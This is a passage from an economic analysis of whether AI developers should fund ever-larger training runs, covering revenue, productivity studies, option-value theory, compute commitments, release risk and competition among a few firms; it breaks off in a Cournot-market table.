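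Anthropic's revenue totals look somewhat high next to OpenAI's because, when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share. Even so, Anthropic's revenue clearly grew, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%.

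Claude Code's growth nearly stopped in July, when its run rate stayed between $14.3 billion and $14.5 billion for most of the month. Anthropic's total revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, down from the nearly 150% that the half-year figure implies for the second. DoNews suggests that Claude Code had already won over the developers who were easiest to convert. Some of those developers may also have moved to Codex, which grew 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August, compared with 5.2% for Claude Code.

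### Do the tools save time?

High revenue shows that customers expect to benefit, but they can be wrong about how much. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers. They completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly chose whether to allow AI tools. When they could use AI, the programmers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

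Dubach (2026) notes that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them 20% faster. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The result also fits the thresholds above, because someone who knows a project very well can often make a change quickly by hand, and checking an agent's attempt may take nearly as long.

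METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The estimates shifted towards a benefit from AI. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but Dubach reports that both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%.

*METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) warns against reading this as an 18% gain. Many developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. AI would probably have helped most on those tasks, so the trial may understate the benefit. METR also lowered the pay for taking part and had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) calls the data "an unreliable signal"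 of current productivity.

METR has also surveyed technical workers, who said in early 2026 that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable, according to VibecodedThis's *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*. The first trial is a good reason to distrust such answers. The developers' refusal to work without AI is perhaps better evidence, since they were giving up paid work, but it shows what they prefer and is only weak evidence of how much more they produce.

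Companies also report gains from coding assistance. In a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ, the best-performing companies reported productivity gains of 48% and the others 32%. Battery Ventures surveyed 100 senior technology leaders about AI projects of every kind, and only 16% saw a positive return on more than half of their projects. In the same survey, 94% said their organisations had no consistent way to evaluate the returns.

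A large gain in coding speed can also yield only a small gain for the whole company. Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development time, with the rest going to work such as design, review and release. If the share is 30%, writing code twice as fast saves 15% of the total time, and even instant code would save only 30%. Agents can save more as they take over testing and review, but faster coding can add to the review work if agents produce more code than people can check.

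### A $165,000 rewrite

In 2026 Jarred Sumner, the author of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used Claude to move about 500,000 lines of Bun's code to the programming language Rust in 11 days. He ran about 50 Claude Code workflows, which together produced up to 1,300 lines a minute. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, the job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices, and Sumner thought it would have taken a small team a year without Claude.

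If that team had been five engineers who each cost $200,000 a year, the old method would have cost $1 million. The AI bill is about 17% of that, and Sumner's 11 days add less than $10,000. The saving is probably large, but that conclusion depends on one engineer's estimate of a project that never happened. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which sells Claude.

Doing the rewrite by hand would also have meant a year without bug fixes or new features, so Sumner might never have attempted it. If so, the agents produced a better program but saved no wages.

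Nobody can read a million new lines of code carefully in 11 days, so Sumner relied on a test suite with a million checks and on other agents that reviewed the code, as Willison explains. When he found a fault, he changed the process that had generated the code rather than the individual lines. Anthropic then shipped the new version inside Claude Code, where hardly anyone noticed a difference except that it started 10% faster.

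Rewriting an existing program suits AI unusually well. The old program defines exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had tests to check the new version against. A team designing a new product first has to decide what the product should do, and it can't use existing tests to make that decision.

The bill is also small enough that little of the value may reach the firm that trained the model. A customer who paid $165,000 for a rewrite worth $1 million would keep most of the benefit. An AI developer would need about 67,000 such jobs a year to bring in the $11 billion that a $10 billion run requires.

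### How much more will customers pay?

Competition limits how much of that saving a developer can keep by raising prices. Open-weight models cost American businesses an average of $0.13 per million tokens in 2026, compared with about $0.70 for closed models, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Open models' share of usage rose from 11% to 19% in a year, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%, so closed models still account for most of both. For now, businesses pay about five times as much per token for the best models, which supports the case for training them.

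Developers also make their own models cheaper to use. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Customers would have to run 67% more tasks for Anthropic's revenue from that work to stay the same. Usage has been growing much faster than that. Agent traffic on OpenRouter rose 37-fold between early February and the autumn, though this traffic is measured in tokens, and an agent can use many tokens without finishing anything useful.

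Some of this usage was wasteful. SemiAnalysis reports that Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days after an internal leaderboard encouraged them to compete for titles such as "Token Legend". Some had agents do research for hours just to raise their scores. The heaviest user used about 280 billion tokens, which would cost almost $200,000 at the average price of a closed model. Meta took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported the spending.

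Other companies spent more than they had planned. Uber used up its annual budget for Claude Code and Codex in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, with exceptions on request. That limit still allows $18,000 a year per employee, or about 14% of the median American developer's pay.

If every software developer in the United States spent up to Uber's limit, the total would be about $30 billion a year, close to the whole coding market in September 2026. A $10 billion run looks affordable on that basis. A $100 billion run needs $111 billion a year, which would require employers to spend about $65,000 per American developer, nearly half of the median pay. Customers abroad would lower that figure, but at such prices many companies would want the spending to reduce their wage bills.

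Most business spending on AI has so far come from outside labour budgets. Menlo found that new budgets supplied 55% of it, and SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the share from software budgets at 22%, which would leave about 23% from labour budgets. If coding follows the same pattern, companies have moved about $8 billion a year from wages to coding products, or 3% to 4% of the American wage bill for developers. Spending can keep growing for some time without large cuts in staff, but new budgets are easier to cancel if the benefits don't appear.

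Menlo argues that AI already pays, because businesses spend $1.70 on using AI for every dollar that goes into developing models. At a 60% gross margin, $1.70 of revenue leaves $1.02, which barely covers that dollar. The ratio also counts spending on cloud companies and independent software firms, not all of which train models. But it leaves out consumer subscriptions, and some of the development spending is on models that don't bring in revenue yet.

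### Gains in the developers' own research

A coding model can earn its developer revenue and also reduce the cost of the next model. According to SmarterX, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its own software, and that its engineers produced about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the baseline for code output as 2021 to 2024. Ducellier (2026) reports in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* that Claude's share of the code had reached 90% by October.

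These numbers show that Anthropic's engineers work very differently now, but the eightfold increase in code overstates their progress. Agents often write longer programs than people would for the same task, and engineers are more likely to build things they would once have skipped when code is easier to produce. Revenue per employee is harder to inflate. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any other large public technology company. AI may have helped small teams serve so many customers, though a firm whose main expense is chips would have high revenue per employee anyway.

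The possible saving on salaries is limited. In the four models Cottier's team studied, research staff made up 29% to 49% of development costs. If agents let a firm do the same research with half the staff, those costs would fall by 15% to 25%, and hardware would still account for most of the bill.

Faster progress could be worth more. Hao and Merrill's figures imply that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. If coding agents raised that to fourfold, then after one year the firm could spend $7.5 billion on a run that would otherwise have cost $10 billion, or spend the full $10 billion and get a better model. Anthropic's published figures are counts of code, so they can't show whether anything like this has happened. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so an engineer who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week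 for the results.

Anthropic nevertheless treats this second return as essential. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having models build their successors. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not do this. Fully automated AI research could justify far larger runs than the savings estimated here could, but a firm that counts on it today is paying for a result nobody has yet measured.

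## Why go in steps instead of building the largest run at once?

A firm that believes very large models will pay off could skip the smaller ones and build the largest run it can finance. Shulman assumes that firms won't do this, because going in steps lets them look at each result before deciding whether to continue. Economists call the value of being able to decide later, with more information, "option value."

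### A $100 billion run with and without a trial

Suppose a firm is considering a $100 billion run. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the model will do a great deal of skilled work and return $400 billion, and an 80% chance that it will be an ordinary improvement and return $20 billion. The expected return is 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 20 = $96 billion, so the firm would lose $4 billion on average and shouldn't pay for the run.

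Now suppose the firm can first do a $10 billion run that earns back $8 billion from customers and shows for certain which kind of model the larger run would produce. The trial costs a net $2 billion. One time in five, it shows that the larger run would succeed, and the firm goes ahead and makes $300 billion. Otherwise the firm stops. The plan is worth 0.2 × 300 − 2 = $58 billion, although the larger run is no cheaper and no more likely to succeed. The firm gains because it avoids an $80 billion loss four times out of five.

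Real trials are less reliable. Suppose this trial looks good in 90% of cases where the large run would succeed and in 20% of cases where it would fail.

| Large run would | Sign from the trial | Probability | Firm's decision | Contribution to expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed | Good | 18% | Build | +$54.0 billion |
| Succeed | Bad | 2% | Stop | none |
| Fail | Good | 16% | Build | −$12.8 billion |
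| Fail | Bad | 64% | Stop | none |

After paying for the trial, the firm expects to make about $39 billion, which is still far better than building at once, even though almost half (16 out of 34) of the large runs it approves will fail. A trial can also change what the firm builds next, as GPT-4.5 did when OpenAI moved on to smaller models with more reinforcement learning.

But the trial takes time, and a rival may take some of the market during it. For every 1% of the $400 billion payoff lost to the delay, the plan's value falls by $0.72 billion, reaching zero at a loss of about 54%.

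The firm can tolerate that much delay only because it started out pessimistic. If it had put the chance of success at 50%, building at once would be worth $110 billion and running the trial first would be worth $125 billion. Skipping the trial would then be better if the delay cost more than about 8% of the payoff. Two firms with the same costs and rivals can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to go in steps if one is more confident about what the large run will produce.

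### Learning by spending and learning by waiting

The general theory of such decisions is much older than large AI models. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, studied projects in which a firm pays as it goes, can stop at any time, and receives the benefit only at the end. One of their examples is a seismic test before drilling for oil. Even if the well looks like a bad investment on average, the test can be worth buying because it is cheap and might reveal a rich field.

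They derived a rule for when to continue. Let C be the expected cost of finishing the project, μ the expected benefit, and σ the standard deviation of the benefit, which measures how uncertain it is. The benefit follows a normal distribution, and uncertainty shrinks in step with the remaining cost, so a firm with half the cost still to pay also has half the uncertainty left. The firm should continue if

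C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ]

where Y is a normal random variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of all the values of Y that are at least μ. The table gives the smallest expected benefit that justifies continuing, worked out from this formula.

| Uncertainty (σ) as a multiple of remaining cost | Smallest expected benefit, as a share of remaining cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
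| 0.5 | 79% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 1.25 | 0% |
| 1.5 | −32% |

With no uncertainty, this is the ordinary rule that benefits must cover costs. As uncertainty grows, the firm should be willing to start projects with lower expected benefits. In the last row, it should start even when the expected benefit is negative, because it would stop before it received a bad outcome and would keep the good ones.

AI developers have an advantage over the firm Roberts and Weitzman describe, because they can sell the model from each step, whereas a half-finished research project earns nothing. But they have less chance to learn as they spend. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the firm can review the project continuously and learns a little from every dollar. A training run is a single large expense, and if customers have a quality threshold, a developer may learn very little about demand above it from a model just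 below it.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that uncertainty is a reason to hold back. They considered a firm that can pay a fixed cost F at any time for a project whose value V moves up and down at random. Spending teaches the firm nothing, because V moves in the same way whether or not the firm has invested. If the firm waits, it can invest when V rises and walk away when V falls. Once it has paid, it can't get the money back. It should therefore wait until V reaches

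V* = F × ε / (ε − 1), where ε = ½ + √(¼ + 2ρ/σ²)

Here ρ is the discount rate and σ is the yearly standard deviation of changes in V, which has no upward or downward trend in this version. If ρ is 2% and σ is about 14% (a variance of 0.02), then ε is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. A project that would only break even today is still worth 25 cents per dollar of its cost, because the firm can invest later. The published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), also found that waiting for benefits of twice the cost was best under reasonable assumptions. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook also treats the chance to invest as an option, which a firm gives up when it spends the money.

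Waiting is worth less to a firm that could lose its opportunity. McDonald and Siegel describe an "unprotected innovator", whose product becomes worthless if somebody else brings out a better one. Their formula adds the yearly chance of this to ρ. A 10% chance lowers the threshold from 2 times the cost to 1.33 times, and a 50% chance lowers it to 1.15. AI developers are clearly unprotected innovators, given how quickly a model loses its share of the market. But their revenue is also much harder to predict than a standard deviation of 14% implies. With a standard deviation of 60%, the threshold would be back at about 1.8 times the cost, even with a 50% yearly chance of losing everything.

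Whether a firm should start early or wait depends largely on how it can learn what it needs to know. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates technical uncertainty, which a firm can resolve only by doing the project, from uncertainty about the price of labour and materials, which depends on events outside the firm. An AI developer has to train a larger model to find out what it can do, but has to wait to find out what chips and electricity will cost in 2028. Demand is somewhere in between. A firm can learn a good deal about it by selling a smaller model, which is a reason to take a small step instead of a large one or none.

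### The falling price of a given result

AI firms also have a reason to wait that doesn't depend on uncertainty. Chips and training methods keep improving, so the same result gets cheaper every year.

Epoch AI used this to estimate how long a training run should last. It puts progress in methods at 3 times a year and in chips' performance per dollar at 1.35 times a year, or about 4.05 times together. Suppose a firm wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. If it starts later, it can use better chips and methods, but it has less time to train. A run lasting L years then delivers an amount of effective compute proportional to

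L × 4.05^(−L)

which is greatest when L = 1/ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Beyond that, a firm would do better to start later. Epoch AI gives a range of 6 to 14 months because both rates of progress are uncertain.

At the same rates, a result that costs $100 billion today would cost about $6 billion in two years (100 / 4.05²). This is perhaps the simplest argument against building the largest run at once. But a firm that waits gives up two years of revenue. Researchers also have to discover the better methods, partly by training large models, so progress in methods would slow if every firm waited.

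The limit on the length of a run also makes each future step more expensive up front. Training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. On current trends, leading runs will reach nine months around 2027. After that, a firm that wants a larger run will have to buy or rent more chips, because it can no longer run the same chips for longer.

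### Ordering the next cluster before the last result

In the example, the firm sees the result of the $10 billion run and then decides whether to pay for the $100 billion run. In practice, the larger run would need a data centre, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei says takes "a year or two" to build and reserve.

At the recent pace, spending on the largest run rises tenfold in about 22 months. Suppose one run starts in January, the next starts 22 months later, and training and testing take six months. If the firm has to order the second cluster a year ahead, it will have sold the first model for only four months when it orders. If it has to order two years ahead, it must do so two months before the first run begins, relying on forecasts instead of results.

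Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, analysed how construction time affects the decision to invest. In their main example, a factory costs $6 million, and the firm can spend at most $1 million a year on it, so construction takes at least six years. The value of a finished factory varies by about 20% a year. A firm that simply compared discounted costs and benefits would go ahead once a finished factory was worth about $8.1 million. Majd and Pindyck found that the firm should wait until a finished factory was worth $11.0 million, or $24.5 million if the value varied by 40% a year.

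Once the firm has spent half the money, a value of $5.2 million is enough to justify finishing, because only the remaining cost matters. This helps explain why a firm might hesitate for a long time over a data centre, then complete it even though its prospects have worsened. Majd and Pindyck also assume that the firm can halt construction and resume it later for free. An AI developer that has signed a data centre contract usually can't, which makes the first decision even harder.

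Amodei described the problem in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to an annual rate of about $10 billion. Two more years of such growth would take the rate to $100 billion by the end of 2026 and to $1 trillion a year later. To serve that demand, Anthropic would have had to commit long in advance to about $1 trillion of compute a year.

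| Growth in revenue | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Share of a $1 trillion compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1 trillion | 100% |
| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | 25% |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | 10% |

Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue would be too little, and that no hedge could then save the company from bankruptcy. He therefore planned for "hundreds of billions, not trillions", and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away. He was much more confident about the technology than about the revenue. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thought models as capable as "a country of geniuses" could arrive within one or two years, but that trillions of dollars in revenue might take one to five years longer.

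Demand proved hard to forecast in the following months. Tenfold annual growth, Anthropic's most optimistic trend, would have taken its run rate to about $38 billion by the end of July, but it reached $65 billion. Revenue then grew 45% in the third quarter. At that pace it would grow 4.4-fold over a year, which is slower than the fivefold rate that Amodei had described as a path to bankruptcy.

Buying too little compute also costs money. When demand exceeded its long-term capacity, Anthropic had to rent extra compute at short notice and at higher rates. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, report that this cost $5.0 billion in one quarter.

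### How a firm can limit the loss

A firm that orders too large a cluster can avoid losing the whole cost by using the chips for something else, renting them to another company, or arranging for them to arrive in batches.

The easiest change is to shift compute between training and inference. In Amodei's simplified model, a firm spends $100 billion a year on compute, and each dollar spent on inference supports three dollars of revenue. Any compute that customers don't need goes to research and training. The middle row below is his example, and the other rows follow from the same assumptions.

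| Yearly revenue | Compute for inference | Compute left for research and training | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $240 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion | $140 billion |

The firm decides how much compute to buy, but customer demand largely determines how much is left for the next training run. If demand is weak, the firm has plenty of chips for a larger run but loses money. If demand is strong, it makes a large profit but may have too few chips to keep up with its rivals. Amodei called this a "hellish demand prediction problem".

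If demand is weak, a firm can use its spare chips for training, but this helps only a little. Amodei pointed out that raising the share of chips used for research from 50% to 70% makes the next model only 1.4 times larger. That is about a seventh of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale.

Renting out spare chips can recover more. For example, SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI company and has a very large cluster, agreed between May and October 2026 to rent its competitor Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

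Resale makes the first decision less risky and the trial less valuable. In the earlier example, suppose the firm can recover $40 billion of the $100 billion if the large run fails. Building at once is then worth $28 billion instead of losing $4 billion, and running the trial first is worth about $46 billion. A delay that cost a quarter of the good payoff would now make building at once the better plan. McDonald and Siegel describe the extreme case, in which a firm that could always recover its costs would gain nothing by waiting.

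But resale works best when only one firm has made a mistake. SpaceX could rent out its chips on such a scale because Anthropic had more customers than it could serve. If customers lost interest in AI generally, every developer would have spare chips at once, and few would be able to rent them out.

Contracts can also divide a large commitment into smaller ones. Forlini reports that Anthropic's agreements for $417 billion of compute start in 2026 and 2027, and that a further $125 billion to $150 billion starts between 2028 and 2031. Cape Fear Advisors add that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or allow termination. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, one from January 2027 and the other from March 2027. At full delivery they cost about $3.1 billion a month, so after those dates Anthropic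 could give notice and pay for only about $9 billion more compute.

SpaceX also has the right to leave, so it could take back the chips when Anthropic needed them most. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

Most of Anthropic's commitments are harder to escape. The total reached $900.9 billion in the November version of its stock-market filing (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). The company must pay much of it whether or not it uses the compute, while its customers can often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026, customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services.

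The commitments also last much longer than any model. Some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, and its chip leases run for five (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). A five-year lease is therefore a bet on a long series of models that the company hasn't yet designed. If the firm can't cancel the lease, it ties up future income much as a purchase would.

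Even so, Anthropic is taking a far smaller risk than the one Amodei described. About $70.7 billion of the total is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and third-quarter revenue was running at about $67 billion a year. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by nearly 60% from its third-quarter rate to match that average, whereas buying $1 trillion of compute a year would have required it to grow nearly fifteenfold. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand in October, enough to cover the first year's payments without any revenue. However, he expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has ordered, so the commitments will probably grow.

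### When a finished model is unsafe to release

The risks described so far are that a larger run produces a disappointing model (technical risk) or that customers are slow to pay for a good one (demand risk). A firm can also train a very capable model and then decide that it is unsafe to release (release risk). Release risk became a practical concern for the leading developers in 2026.

Concerns about a model's abilities can delay it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra because of concerns about its hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model for that reason. A delay matters more when a model will soon be replaced. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, so releasing it a month later would have cut that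 time by a quarter if its successor had still arrived on the same date.

A firm may also release a model without its most dangerous abilities. In September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI could then earn most of the revenue it had expected, and security companies might pay well for the restricted abilities.

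The most expensive outcome is a model the firm never sells. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report for Axios, drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, though neither company has announced such a policy. OpenAI did confirm that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

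A firm can benefit from using a model it doesn't release, though probably much less than from selling it. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, which its staff were using "heavily" for coding and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said Model 2 was one of many exploratory models it had never intended to release, so it isn't an example of a product withheld over safety concerns. An Anthropic spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve security. A firm that takes the danger seriously may therefore have to hold back before training a model as well as before selling it.

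In the worked example, a chance that the firm can't release a successful model has the same effect as a delay that reduces the payoff. If an unreleased model is worth nothing, a 25% chance lowers the value of the plan with an imperfect trial from $39 billion to $21 billion, and a 54% chance lowers it to zero. The risk is also likely to be greatest when the run succeeds, because the abilities that would make a model worth $400 billion are closely related to the ones that make it dangerous.

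Going in steps should help, since a firm can study a smaller model's behaviour before it trains a larger one. But a smaller model may be harmless only because it is less capable, and the tests are becoming less informative. Anthropic reported that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its assessments of earlier models because its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in ability. A firm can therefore finish a successful $10 billion run with a fairly good forecast of the next model's loss and some evidence about demand, but very little idea whether it will be able to release that model.

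## Do rivals force firms to take the next step early?

A firm could wait for a larger run to get cheaper, but if it has competitors, it may lose customers to them while it waits. An example with two firms shows how both can end up paying for a larger run sooner than either wanted.

### Two firms and a $10 billion run

Suppose two firms sell similar models, and each expects $12 billion of gross profit over the next two years. Either can pay $10 billion now for a better model, or wait two years, when the same model should cost about $0.6 billion. If only one firm pays now, it takes $9 billion of gross profit from its rival and earns another $4 billion from new customers. If both pay now, neither takes customers from the other, and they share the $4 billion from new customers.

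The $9 billion is three quarters of the rival's gross profit. Zhang and colleagues' estimate implies roughly this fraction, since a developer that kept only 13% of its share after a year would lose about three quarters of its revenue over two years. The table shows one firm's profit after paying for any run.

| | Rival waits | Rival spends |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | $12 billion | $3 billion |
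| Firm spends | $15 billion | $4 billion |

The firm earns $3 billion more by spending than by waiting if its rival waits, and $1 billion more if its rival spends. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms therefore spend and make $4 billion each, although they would have made $12 billion each if both had waited.

With these numbers, the trap exists only when a run costs between $2 billion and $11 billion. In that range, both firms buy the run and regret it. Below $2 billion, the run is worth buying even if both firms buy it. Above $13 billion, a firm loses money even if it has the better model to itself, so neither buys. Rivals can therefore push a firm into a $10 billion run, but they could push it into a $100 billion run only if about nine times as much profit were at stake.

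### What executives have said about spending too little

On Alphabet's results call in July 2024, Pichai said that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. He reasoned that Google could find other uses for any data centres it didn't need. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly and being unprepared if superintelligence arrived early. Both men had shareholders to persuade, but their reasoning matches the table, in which a firm does worst if it waits while its rival spends.

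Amodei was more cautious in *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026). He asked whether a firm would gain much more from buying $1 trillion of compute a year than from buying $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei agreed that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He suspected that some rivals had not "written down the spreadsheet".

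That possibility is missing from the table, where the firm that spends always survives to collect its profit. But Amodei also said that Anthropic was buying about as much compute as the biggest players, and its commitments had passed $900 billion by November. He planned to keep up with his rivals but was cautious about how far to exceed them.

In July 2026, senior employees of several AI developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

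These statements are fairly good evidence that firms feel pressure from rivals, but they don't show how much of the spending it causes. A firm that expected a run to pay for itself would spend the money anyway, and blaming competitors is convenient. OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August without waiting for anyone else, so a firm can slow down alone, at least for a while.

### What it costs to catch up

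A firm that waits may be able to copy the leader's results, which reduces the pressure to go first. Suppose the firm that waits in the example can spend $1 billion to imitate its rival's model, which cuts its loss of gross profit from $9 billion to $3 billion. A firm whose rival spends makes $8 billion by waiting and copying, compared with $4 billion by spending. A firm whose rival waits makes $9 billion by spending, compared with $12 billion by waiting. Each firm now does better by waiting, whatever the other does.

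The Chinese developer DeepSeek made this idea famous. In December 2024 it published V3, an open-weight model that matched leading American models on many tests. It put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, which it said excluded earlier research and experiments. That cost was in line with the general trend. If the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year, GPT-4's $40 million run of March 2023 would have cost roughly $3.5 million by the time V3 appeared. When DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 followed in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, but the big American firms went on to increase their spending.

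The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, which also publish open-weight models, give a better idea of the full cost of following. Each spent less than a twentieth as much on R&D compute as OpenAI did. Denain and Wu say a follower can save money by reading published research, hearing rumours, studying how a leading model behaves, or learning that something is possible and concentrating on that.

A follower can also train its model on a leader's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If the average exchange used 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, collecting them would have cost about $390,000. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of training Claude, though MiniMax still had to pay for its own training and experiments.

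Cheap copying hasn't stopped the leaders from spending, probably because copying takes time and the copies aren't quite as good. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about half of a developer's lead in capability remains after a year, and most business spending on models still goes to closed ones. For now, the leaders' position looks closer to the first version of the example than to the version with copying.

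### Does a spending lead wear away?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a leader's advantage would shrink even if nobody copied its models. They compare a leader whose training budget grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every model. Both start with $1,000 in 2017, and both benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold a year). Loss follows a scaling law for compute, C:

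L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The meek developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8), and the leader's grows 14-fold. The table is calculated from these growth rates and shows each loss as the amount above the irreducible loss of 1.7.

| Years since 2017 | Leader's budget | Meek model's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
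| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $196 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after about 3.3 years and then narrows, even though the leader's budget is growing faster than ever in dollars. By then the leader has little reducible loss left, while the meek developer is still improving quickly. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that in the long run, no firm may be able to keep a large advantage just by having more capital.

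The small gap depends mostly on the assumption about methods. It implies that $1,000 in 2027 trains as good a model as $860 million would have in 2017, which is a very generous assumption for a developer with no research staff. If the meek developer got the better chips but none of the better methods, the gap after ten years would be 0.49 instead of 0.09. Secrecy therefore matters more than money in this argument, and a leader that can keep its methods to itself for a year or two has a real advantage.

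A small gap in loss can also matter a lot to customers. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row, as most valuable work does. They are uncertain whether their model applies to reinforcement learning and artificial training data, because they assume that every developer trains models to predict the same fixed body of human text. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from those methods.

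Their evidence is mixed. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But the gap between small open models and the best ones seemed constant or growing, though they call those data inconclusive.

### Can a few firms keep their margins?

If a lead wears away this quickly, competition might drive prices down until nobody could recover the cost of training. Amodei told Patel that he doesn't expect this, because only three or four firms will be able to afford to compete. He compared the industry to a Cournot market, in which each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given.

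Suppose the price is 10 − Q dollars when the firms together sell Q units, and each unit costs $1 to serve. With N identical firms, the price settles at (10 + N) / (N + 1) dollars, and each firm earns a gross profit of 81 / (N + 1)² dollars.

| Number of firms | Price | Gross margin | Gross profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.50 | 82% | 20.3 |
| 3 | $3.25 | 69% | 5.1 |
| 4 | $2.80 | 64% | 3.2 |
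| 10 | $1.82 | 45% | 0.7 |

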